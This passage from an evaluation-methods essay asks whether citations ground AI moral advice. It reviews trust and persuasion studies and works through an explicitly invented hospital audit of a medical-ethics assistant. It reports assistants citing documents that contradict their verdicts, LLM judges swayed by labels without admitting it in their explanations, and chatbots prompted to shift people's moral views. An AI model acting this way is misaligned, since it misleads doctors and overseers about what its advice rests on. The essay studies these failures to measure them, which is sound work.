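| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Five citations did no better than one, but that may not hold when people see two answers side by side. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes 12,000 votes on AI search answers in which the number of citations influenced people's preferences.

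After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that having a citation raised trust by 0.39 points and that making the citation random lowered it by 0.27. They say in the abstract that the gain held even for random citations, but they never compare all the random-citation answers with the uncited ones. Together, the estimates imply a gain of about 0.13 points for random citations. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so a gain that small could easily be chance. The only direct comparison used random-citation answers whose links participants had checked. These averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for uncited answers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

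The 0.27-point gap in trust between answers with random and relevant citations is also hard to explain. The two kinds of citation looked the same until a participant moved the mouse over the number to see the web address, which participants did for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). If readers could recognise only a tenth of the random citations, trust in that tenth would have to fall by 2.7 points to produce the gap. But the checked answers averaged 7.55, and Ding and colleagues found no significant change in trust on the questions that followed a check.

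Some of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the groups. The analysis treated 3,040 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. If ratings by the same person correlate at 0.3, for example, the standard errors should be nearly twice as large. The gain from having a citation would still be statistically significant, but the loss from a random one would not.

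*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger, preregistered trial with 4,927 US adults. Participants read Google's AI summaries on nine public issues, and one group's summaries included reference links. The links raised trust by 0.09 on a seven-point scale, and broken, invalid or invented references made no detectable difference. But the faulty version replaced only one reference in each of seven summaries. The other two summaries stayed the same because their original references were already faulty. The trial suggests that readers overlook a single bad reference, but it doesn't show that a set of worthless references raises trust as much as a good set.

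The effect also varied by topic. Links raised trust in answers about inflation, jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police, but had no significant effect on trust in answers about gun control, immigration or healthcare. The last three topics are closer to moral disputes, which is one reason to doubt that the average gain carries over to moral advice, although the questions concerned consequences such as crime rates.

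Sources can also help readers tell good answers from bad ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. A trial that reports only average trust would not show this benefit.

### Why checking goes with lower trust

In the trial by Ding and colleagues, people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Participants chose when to check, so this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source. A vague or implausible answer could also cause both the check and the low rating. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of distrust, and their statistical model uses trust to predict checking.

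Other studies found the opposite association. Li and Aral report that people who trusted AI search results more also clicked on them more but spent less time on them. In a survey covered by PPC Land's *Public trust in AI generated news remains low despite rising usage*, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they clicked through to the sources, against 20% of those who distrusted them. People who distrust AI answers may also ignore the links. To measure how checking affects trust, researchers have to randomise something that makes people check.

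How often people check citations depends on the setting. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a third of people who had seen AI search answers said they clicked the source links always or often. Observed rates are lower. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of any system tested, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking them. But in a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where the evidence was easy to open, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim. Those participants were asked to judge whether the AI was right, which a doctor in a hurry may not see as part of asking for advice.

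### Moral advice with and without an argument

In the closest large experiment on moral advice, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) varied whether the advice came with an argument. They analysed answers from 1,269 people about the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, which will kill the stranger. Before judging whether pushing was right, participants read advice for or against it, which the researchers attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor".

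| Adviser | Argument | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved when advised against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The direction of ChatGPT's advice made a difference of 43 percentage points when the advice included an argument and 54 when it didn't. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the argument's effect somewhere between 25 points less influence and 3 points more, so the argument is unlikely to have made the advice much more influential. Participants did notice the argument, since they rated the advice as more plausible with it than without it (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6).

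Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept advice because it spares them a hard choice, then persuade themselves that it was plausible, much as Haidt's account would predict. Among people who followed reasoned advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79), although the advice was the same. Another explanation is that people expected little of a chatbot in 2023, so they rated a sensible paragraph more highly when they thought one had written it.

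The experiment probably overstates how much the advice mattered. The researchers excluded anyone who could not say afterwards who had given the advice or what it recommended, and people who had paid no attention to the advice were more likely to be excluded. The experiment also had no group without advice, so the figures measure the difference between people given opposite recommendations, not the effect of either recommendation alone.

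The result suggests that supporting material can make advice seem better without making people more likely to follow it. Readers might therefore rate a cited answer as more trustworthy but reach the same conclusions as before, which is a good reason to measure trust and moral judgment separately. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of citations on judgment, because a citation, unlike an argument, brings in an outside authority and gives the reader something to check. The "moral advisor" label changed who was speaking but added no source.

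ChatGPT's advice also dates from December 2022, and Krügel and colleagues note that later versions stopped taking sides on this dilemma. The results come from one short text on each side of one famous case, so they are weak evidence about a current assistant that discusses a patient's situation and cites an ethics code.

### Moral persuasion in newer studies

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested 165 people on 18 moral dilemmas and found that reasons did matter. The researchers played recordings that participants believed were an AI speaking. Some participants heard only an answer, while others also heard a sentence or two appealing to an ethical principle, such as the doctrine of double effect. Those who heard reasons conformed about 0.8 standard deviations more than those who heard only the answer, and roughly as much as people who heard six actors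 agree with one another.

Naming a principle is a little like citing a source, but each message combined the name with a reason, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The measure of conformity is also unclear. Venerina and colleagues say its reference answers came from a control group that received no advice, yet they treat closeness to those answers as conformity to the advice. They may have described the calculation badly, but as written, a closer match would mean the advice had less influence. The result is too uncertain to overturn Krügel and colleagues' finding.

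In the comparison with human pressure, 56% of spoken answers from people who heard the actors differed from the answers they wrote on a private form, compared with less than 3% in both AI groups. Other trials should therefore collect moral judgments in private, since people may agree aloud out of politeness without being persuaded.

Trust in AI may not predict who changes their mind. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) showed 130 younger and older adults ChatGPT's arguments against their own judgments in two trolley dilemmas. Participants reversed their judgment 32% of the time in one dilemma and 37% in the other. General trust in AI did not predict a reversal, but finding the decision difficult did. Nobody answered a second time without seeing a counterargument, so some participants might have changed their answers anyway.

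In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in the weight they gave to rules and 0.98 in the weight they gave to consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment with 274 people, the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, and this was associated with less support for policies the chatbot had not discussed, such as mandatory vaccination.

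Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also found shifts that lasted two weeks. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for a stricter view and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation, so asking readers whether an answer persuaded them is no substitute for measuring their views before and after they read it.

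However, the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat them. The steady average in the control condition could not rule out this drift, because high and low ratings could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out drift as the explanation.

### A trial of citations in moral advice

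No published trial seems to have varied the citations in moral advice while keeping the advice the same. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that much of the research on showing sources uses general-knowledge or fact-checking tasks, not the personal questions people bring to chatbots.

Such a trial could use the diagnosis case. Participants first rate privately, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that the patient should be told. All but one group then read the same answer, which gives the verdict "she should be told" and brief reasons. Everyone then rates the case again. The results in the last column below are invented.

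| Group | What participants see | Average shift towards the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | The case again, without an answer | 1 |
| No citation | The answer alone | 9 |
| Irrelevant citation | The answer, linked to an article on storing medical records | 13 |
| Supporting citation | The answer, linked to an article defending disclosure | 14 |
| Contrary citation | The answer, linked to an article defending the family's request | 12 |

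All three articles should come from the same journal, and the link should show only the journal's name. Readers then can't tell the citations apart without opening them, and the prestige of the source stays constant. The results give three effects:

- **Effect of the advice** = no citation − no advice = 9 − 1 = 8 points
- **Effect of a citation regardless of support** = irrelevant − no citation = 13 − 9 = 4 points
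- **Effect of support** = supporting − irrelevant = 14 − 13 = 1 point

In this example, a citation increases the advice's influence by half, even when the article is unrelated to the question. This would be evidence that citations can make moral advice more persuasive to readers without grounding it.

Detecting effects this small requires large groups. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a true difference, a study needs about 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people per group. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the 4-point effect takes about 610 people per group, and detecting the 1-point effect takes about 9,800.

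The effect of support is small partly because few people open the link. If 10% open it and each of them moves by 10 points, the average moves by only 1 point. The researchers could randomly choose half of each cited group and encourage them to check. In a 2025 pilot, Sohn, Hong and Park encouraged checking by starting some answers with "I'm not sure" (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*). People checked the source 70% of the time with the phrase and 30% without it. The pilot had only six participants, so it is useful as a model for the method but not as evidence of the size of the effect.

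Suppose encouragement raises checking in the contrary group from 10% to 60%, and the average shift towards the verdict falls from 12 to 7. Dividing the change in belief by the change in checking gives the effect of opening the article:

**Effect of checking** = (7 − 12) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = −10 points

This estimate applies to people who check only when encouraged, and it assumes that the encouragement affects belief only by making them check. "I'm not sure" breaks that assumption because it also expresses doubt about the answer. A neutral button such as "Read the source before you decide" would be better. Comparing the supporting group with and without the button would help show whether the button itself makes people suspicious.

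The trial should measure trust in the answer separately from agreement with its verdict. It should also record whether participants open the article and how long they keep it open, since moving the mouse over a link is a weak sign of reading. A second set of groups should receive the opposite verdict, so that the supporting and contrary articles swap roles. Otherwise, a difference between groups might arise only because one article is more persuasive than the other. The trial also needs several cases on which people disagree, because someone who starts at 95 has almost no room to move towards disclosure. The analysis should keep everyone who received an answer, including those who forget what it recommended, and treat repeated ratings by one person as related.

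A follow-up two weeks later would show whether the shifts last, but researchers would have to either leave some people with misleading citations on a serious moral question until then, or explain the deception at once and lose the follow-up. Li and Aral warned participants at the start that they might see fictitious information. A similar warning would be fairer, but it might make participants check the citations more than they normally would. The researchers could reduce the harm by explaining the citations to most participants immediately and following up only those whose citation supported the answer or who saw none.

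## A complete audit with numbers

The following audit and its counts are invented. A hospital uses an assistant that answers medical ethics questions with citations, and the hospital wants to know whether doctors can treat the cited documents as the basis of the advice. An auditor tests the assistant on 200 questions. Like the diagnosis question, they are all about what a doctor should do, not what a particular code requires.

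### Fixing the plan first

The auditor writes down four outcomes before running anything:

- **Source effect:** the attributable rate for an unnamed opposing document, measured against neutral text of equal length and counting only verdicts that move to the opposing side.
- **Name effect:** the further share that move when the same opposing text carries the name of a national bioethics council.
- **Contradicted citations:** among verdicts that resist the unnamed document, the share that cite it as support.
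- **Moved citations:** the share of citations that move in the planting test.

A verdict counts as moved if at least three of five runs give the opposing answer. To keep the arithmetic short, no final answer here is "it depends", which would need its own count.

The auditor also needs to know the smallest effect that would matter, which depends on how the advice will be used, not on statistics. Here the hospital decides that if the documents change fewer than one verdict in ten, doctors shouldn't treat them as the basis of the advice, so the threshold is 10 percentage points.

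That threshold determines the sample. For two arms that use the same questions, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that amounts to:

**Questions needed = 7.85 × (share that move in only one arm − effect²) ÷ effect²**

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. In a pilot on 20 other questions, 5 (25%) moved in only one arm. The audit then needs 7.85 × (0.25 − 0.01) ÷ 0.01, or about 188 questions, which the auditor rounds up to 200. A pilot that small gives only a rough estimate of that share. If the true share were 40%, the audit would need about 306 questions.

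Standard sample-size calculators assume two separate groups, so adapting their output to paired questions is risky. In Kotawala's example, a plausible correction to the output of three common tools gives 515 questions, but the comparison needs 1,028.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI evaluation, treats this kind of advance planning as good practice. The plan should also separate the main comparisons from any added later. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), for example, labels as exploratory any comparison not fixed in writing before the main runs. In this audit, the main comparisons are the source effect and the name effect.

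### The paired calculation

The opposing source moves 44 of the 200 verdicts and the neutral text moves 14. Because both arms use the same questions, the auditor can sort every question into one of four cells:

| | Neutral text moves the verdict | Neutral text doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing source moves the verdict | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| Opposing source doesn't | 6 | 150 | 156 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

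The 158 questions with the same result in both arms carry no information about which arm moves more verdicts, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains for a standard test of paired results. The difference comes from the 36 questions that move only with the source and the 6 that move only with the neutral text:

- **Attributable rate** = (36 − 6) ÷ 200 = 15 points
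- **Standard error** = √(36 + 6 − (36 − 6)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = √37.5 ÷ 200 = 3.06 points
- **95% interval** = 15 ± 1.96 × 3.06 = about 9 to 21 points

The standard error measures how far the result would typically vary with another sample of similar questions. The auditor scores each question +1 if only the source changes the answer, −1 if only the neutral text does, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is the standard deviation of those scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired method for comparing two models.

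The same calculation gives the name effect. The opposing text moves 62 verdicts with the council's name and 44 without it. On 27 questions the verdict moves only with the name, and on 9 it moves only without it, so the effect is (27 − 9) ÷ 200 = 9 points. The standard error is √(36 − 18² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 2.93 points, for an interval of about 3 to 15 points.

Pairing matters more for the name effect than for the source effect. Treating the two arms as separate groups would widen the name effect's interval to 0.4–17.6 points, because that method ignores the 35 questions whose answers move in both arms. The source effect's interval would be 8.3–21.7 points.

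These intervals rely on an approximation that can fail in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of a single model on 100 questions and found that 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. An auditor can check the approximation against Newcombe's interval for paired proportions, which was designed for smaller samples. Here, Newcombe's interval is 8.9 to 21.3 for the source effect and 3.2 to 14.8 for the name effect, so the approximation is good enough.

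| Outcome | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source effect | 44 against 14 of 200 verdicts | 15 points | 9 to 21 |
| Name effect | 62 against 44 of 200 verdicts | 9 points | 3 to 15 |
| Contradicted citations | 39 of 156 resisting verdicts | 25% | 19% to 32% |
| Moved citations | 42 of 300 citations | 14% | 9% to 19% |

For the last row, the auditor used only citations that pointed to the same document in all five earlier runs. None of them switched to a different document in a further control run with nothing planted, so the attributable rate is also 14%.

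### Combining the results

The documents influence some of this assistant's verdicts, but its citations are a poor guide to which ones. The source effect is clearly above zero and probably above the hospital's threshold, but the lower end of the interval is 9 points, which is not quite high enough to establish that the effect exceeds the threshold.

In 156 cases, the opposing document doesn't change the assistant's verdict. In 117 of these, the assistant describes the document as disagreeing or doesn't cite it, and neither is a fault in itself. In the other 39, it cites the document as support for a verdict that contradicts it. Those citations are decorative, and they cast doubt on the assistant's citations of agreeing documents too.

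The name effect is also a problem. With the council's name attached, the document changes 48 more verdicts than neutral text does, or 24 points, and the name accounts for 9 of them. The questions don't ask for the council's position, so its name should have little effect on the verdicts. The interval is wide enough that the effect could be minor or could exceed the hospital's threshold.

The audit didn't compare each argument with a weaker version, so the other 15 points don't show that reasons persuaded the assistant.

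The planting result suggests that the assistant places some citations by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan found a similar rate on one set of factual questions, but this doesn't confirm the result, because their rates varied widely between sets.

Averaging the four results into one grounding score would be a mistake, because they have different denominators and a high source effect could hide a high rate of contradicted citations. Overall, documents sometimes change the verdict, names contribute to this, and a doctor can't tell from the citation which verdicts depend on a document.

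### Two other patterns

The same tests could have produced very different results:

| Outcome | This audit | Decorative assistant | Compliant assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts moved by the opposing source | 44 of 200 | 16 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Verdicts moved by neutral text | 14 of 200 | 14 of 200 | 14 of 200 |
| Source effect | 15 points (9 to 21) | 1 point (−3 to 5) | 53 points (46 to 60) |
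| Name effect | 9 points (3 to 15) | 2 points (−1 to 5) | 2 points (−2 to 6) |
| Contradicted citations | 39 of 156 (25%) | 120 of 184 (65%) | 2 of 80 (3%) |
| Moved citations | 42 of 300 (14%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |

For the decorative assistant, the verdict changes only with the source on 8 questions and only with the neutral text on 6. The whole interval for the source effect lies below 10 points, so the auditor can say that documents don't change its verdicts often enough to matter. An interval of −6 to 12 would also include zero, but it wouldn't justify that conclusion because it extends above 10. When a document contradicts its verdict, this assistant usually still cites it as support. The documents might supply reasons or exceptions, which these four outcomes don't measure, but doctors should treat the verdicts as the model's own.

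The compliant assistant has the largest source effect and the most reliable citations. A doctor who opens a cited document will probably find what the verdict rests on. However, adding one opposing document reverses 60% of its verdicts, so its advice depends heavily on what the search returns. The auditor should next give it weak arguments. If these change about as many verdicts as strong ones do, the assistant is following documents without assessing them, and its good citation results would be no reason to trust its advice.

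### Repeated runs

One run per question is often too few. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), four older models answered each moral dilemma 100 times. All 100 answers agreed in only 302 of 576 combinations of model and dilemma. Stable totals can hide this variation. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* retested Claude Opus 5 on 18 flawed items. The model rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18.

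Extra runs reduce this noise. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. But repeated runs don't add new questions. If the auditor counted five runs of 200 questions as 1,000 independent results, the margin on the source effect would wrongly shrink from 6 points to less than 3.

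Taking the majority of five runs also hides smaller shifts. Suppose a document raises the chance of "withhold" on one question from 5% to 40%. A doctor who asks once has a 40% chance of getting that advice, but the majority of five runs will still be "tell" about two-thirds of the time. The auditor should also report the average share of runs that give each verdict, which is closer to what doctors will experience.

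Setting the model to its least random mode is not a good substitute for repeated runs. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test, and NAAIMES warns that some variation remains even then.

The auditor should also interleave runs from the different arms. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that identical prompts sent days or weeks apart got the same answer between 85.6% and 98.8% of the time, depending on the model. If all the neutral runs were done in one week and all the opposing runs in the next, any change in the service between them would look like an effect of the documents.

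### Several claims from one question

The 300 citations in the planting test come from 100 answers, three from each. Citations in the same answer tend to stay or move together, so they provide less evidence than 300 unrelated ones. Treating them as independent gives an interval of 10% to 18%. If outcomes within an answer correlate at 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 2 × 0.3), or 1.26, and the interval becomes 9% to 19%.

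The auditor can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling. Software draws whole questions at random, with all their citations, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) did this 4,000 times with 304 questions, and notes that resampling single rows would understate the uncertainty.

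If the auditor had produced the 200 questions by wording 40 cases in five ways each, the number of independent questions would be closer to 40 than 200. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that correcting for this kind of overlap tripled the standard error.

### Graders who know the condition

A grader has to decide whether a long answer amounts to "tell" or "withhold", and one who expects the opposing document to work may resolve doubtful cases in its favour. Five such decisions would account for 2.5 of the 15 points. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a similar problem in medical trials. Treatments looked better when the people assessing subjective yes-or-no outcomes knew who had received them. The odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those from trials with blinded assessors (a lower ratio means a larger apparent benefit).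 No such bias appeared in an analysis that combined subjective and objective outcomes, so the risk is mainly in judgment calls.

Model graders need the same precaution. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models scored sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. Scores were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when a set was labeled as the judge's own selection than when it was labeled as another model's, regardless of its true source. A grader's explanation may not reveal such a bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), swapping the labels "old" and "new" on two pieces of creative writing shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the labels.

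Before grading verdicts, the auditor should remove citations, quotations and document names from the answers and shuffle the answers from all arms together. This doesn't work for contradicted citations, because the grader has to read the document to judge how the answer treats it. Two people who don't know what the auditor expects should grade those answers independently, and the auditor should report how often they agree.

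### Testing the version that doctors use

An audit of the underlying model through a developer's interface may not show how the hospital's assistant behaves, because the assistant adds its own instructions, search tool and layout. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, only 35.7% of moral verdicts stayed the same across three ways of presenting the task. NAAIMES warns that even a model with the same name can behave differently under another provider, because providers may compress it or limit how much text it can process. The auditor should test through the hospital's own interface and record the version, provider, settings and dates.

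If the developer updates the model before the report appears, a quick recheck with 50 questions won't be enough. With the same pattern of results, the margin of error on the source effect would be about ±12 points, so the recheck could detect a drop from 15 points to zero but might miss a drop to 8. The report should name the version it tested, and the hospital should repeat the full audit after a major update.

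### What the auditor may write

The results support a summary like this:

We tested version 4.1 of the assistant through the hospital's interface from 2 to 6 March, and supplied the documents ourselves. An unattributed document opposing the assistant's view changed its verdict on 15 more questions per 100 than neutral text did (95% interval 9 to 21). Adding a prestigious name to the same text changed a further 9 per 100 (3 to 15). In 39 of the 156 cases where the verdict did not change, the assistant cited the opposing document as support. When we copied a few words of its answers into other documents, 42 of 300 citations moved to those documents. Doctors should not assume that the advice rests on the documents it cites.

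The audit doesn't support the claim that 15% of the assistant's answers are grounded and 85% are decorative, because it didn't test whether documents supplied reasons or exceptions. It also doesn't support the claim that 14% of citations are unfaithful, because the planting test doesn't measure that. The audit can't show whether the advice is morally right or whether the assistant's own searches are balanced.

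How far the findings generalize depends on how the auditor chose the questions. The US standards agency's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a system's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar ones. The intervals above are for the wider population. If the auditor drew the 200 questions at random from questions doctors had asked, the report can make claims about doctors' ethics questions in general. If the auditor wrote the questions, the report should limit its claims to questions like these and include examples.

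### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | Repair to try | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict doesn't depend on the documents, but the citations suggest that it does | Present the verdict as the assistant's own view, and cite documents only for the rules, facts and arguments they supply | Remove each document and check the reasons and exceptions |
| The assistant cites documents that contradict its verdict | Train it to report the disagreement and respond to it | Opposing document |
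| Citations follow copied words | Penalise moved citations in training | Planting, with paraphrases as well as copies |
| A name changes the verdict | Hide names until the assistant has judged the arguments | Strong and weak arguments, with and without names |
| The verdict follows whichever document arrives | Search for both sides, and have the assistant assess each argument | Weak arguments and the search log |
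| Neutral text changes many verdicts | Tell the doctor that the assistant's answer is unstable | Repeated runs |

The assistant in this audit needs the repairs for contradictory citations, copied words and names. The hospital should be wary of a simpler fix for the contradictory citations, in which software deletes any citation that conflicts with the verdict. That would reduce the 39 cases to zero, but the assistant would still attach agreeing documents to verdicts that don't depend on them, and the audit would no longer detect this.

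The developer also shouldn't tune a repair on the questions that will later be used to test it. NAAIMES recommends separate sets for adjusting a system and for reporting the final result. The hospital can give the developer the original 200 questions and hold back 200 new ones. If about 156 verdicts again stay the same despite the opposing document, the new set will be just large enough to detect a drop in contradicted citations from 25% to 12.5%.
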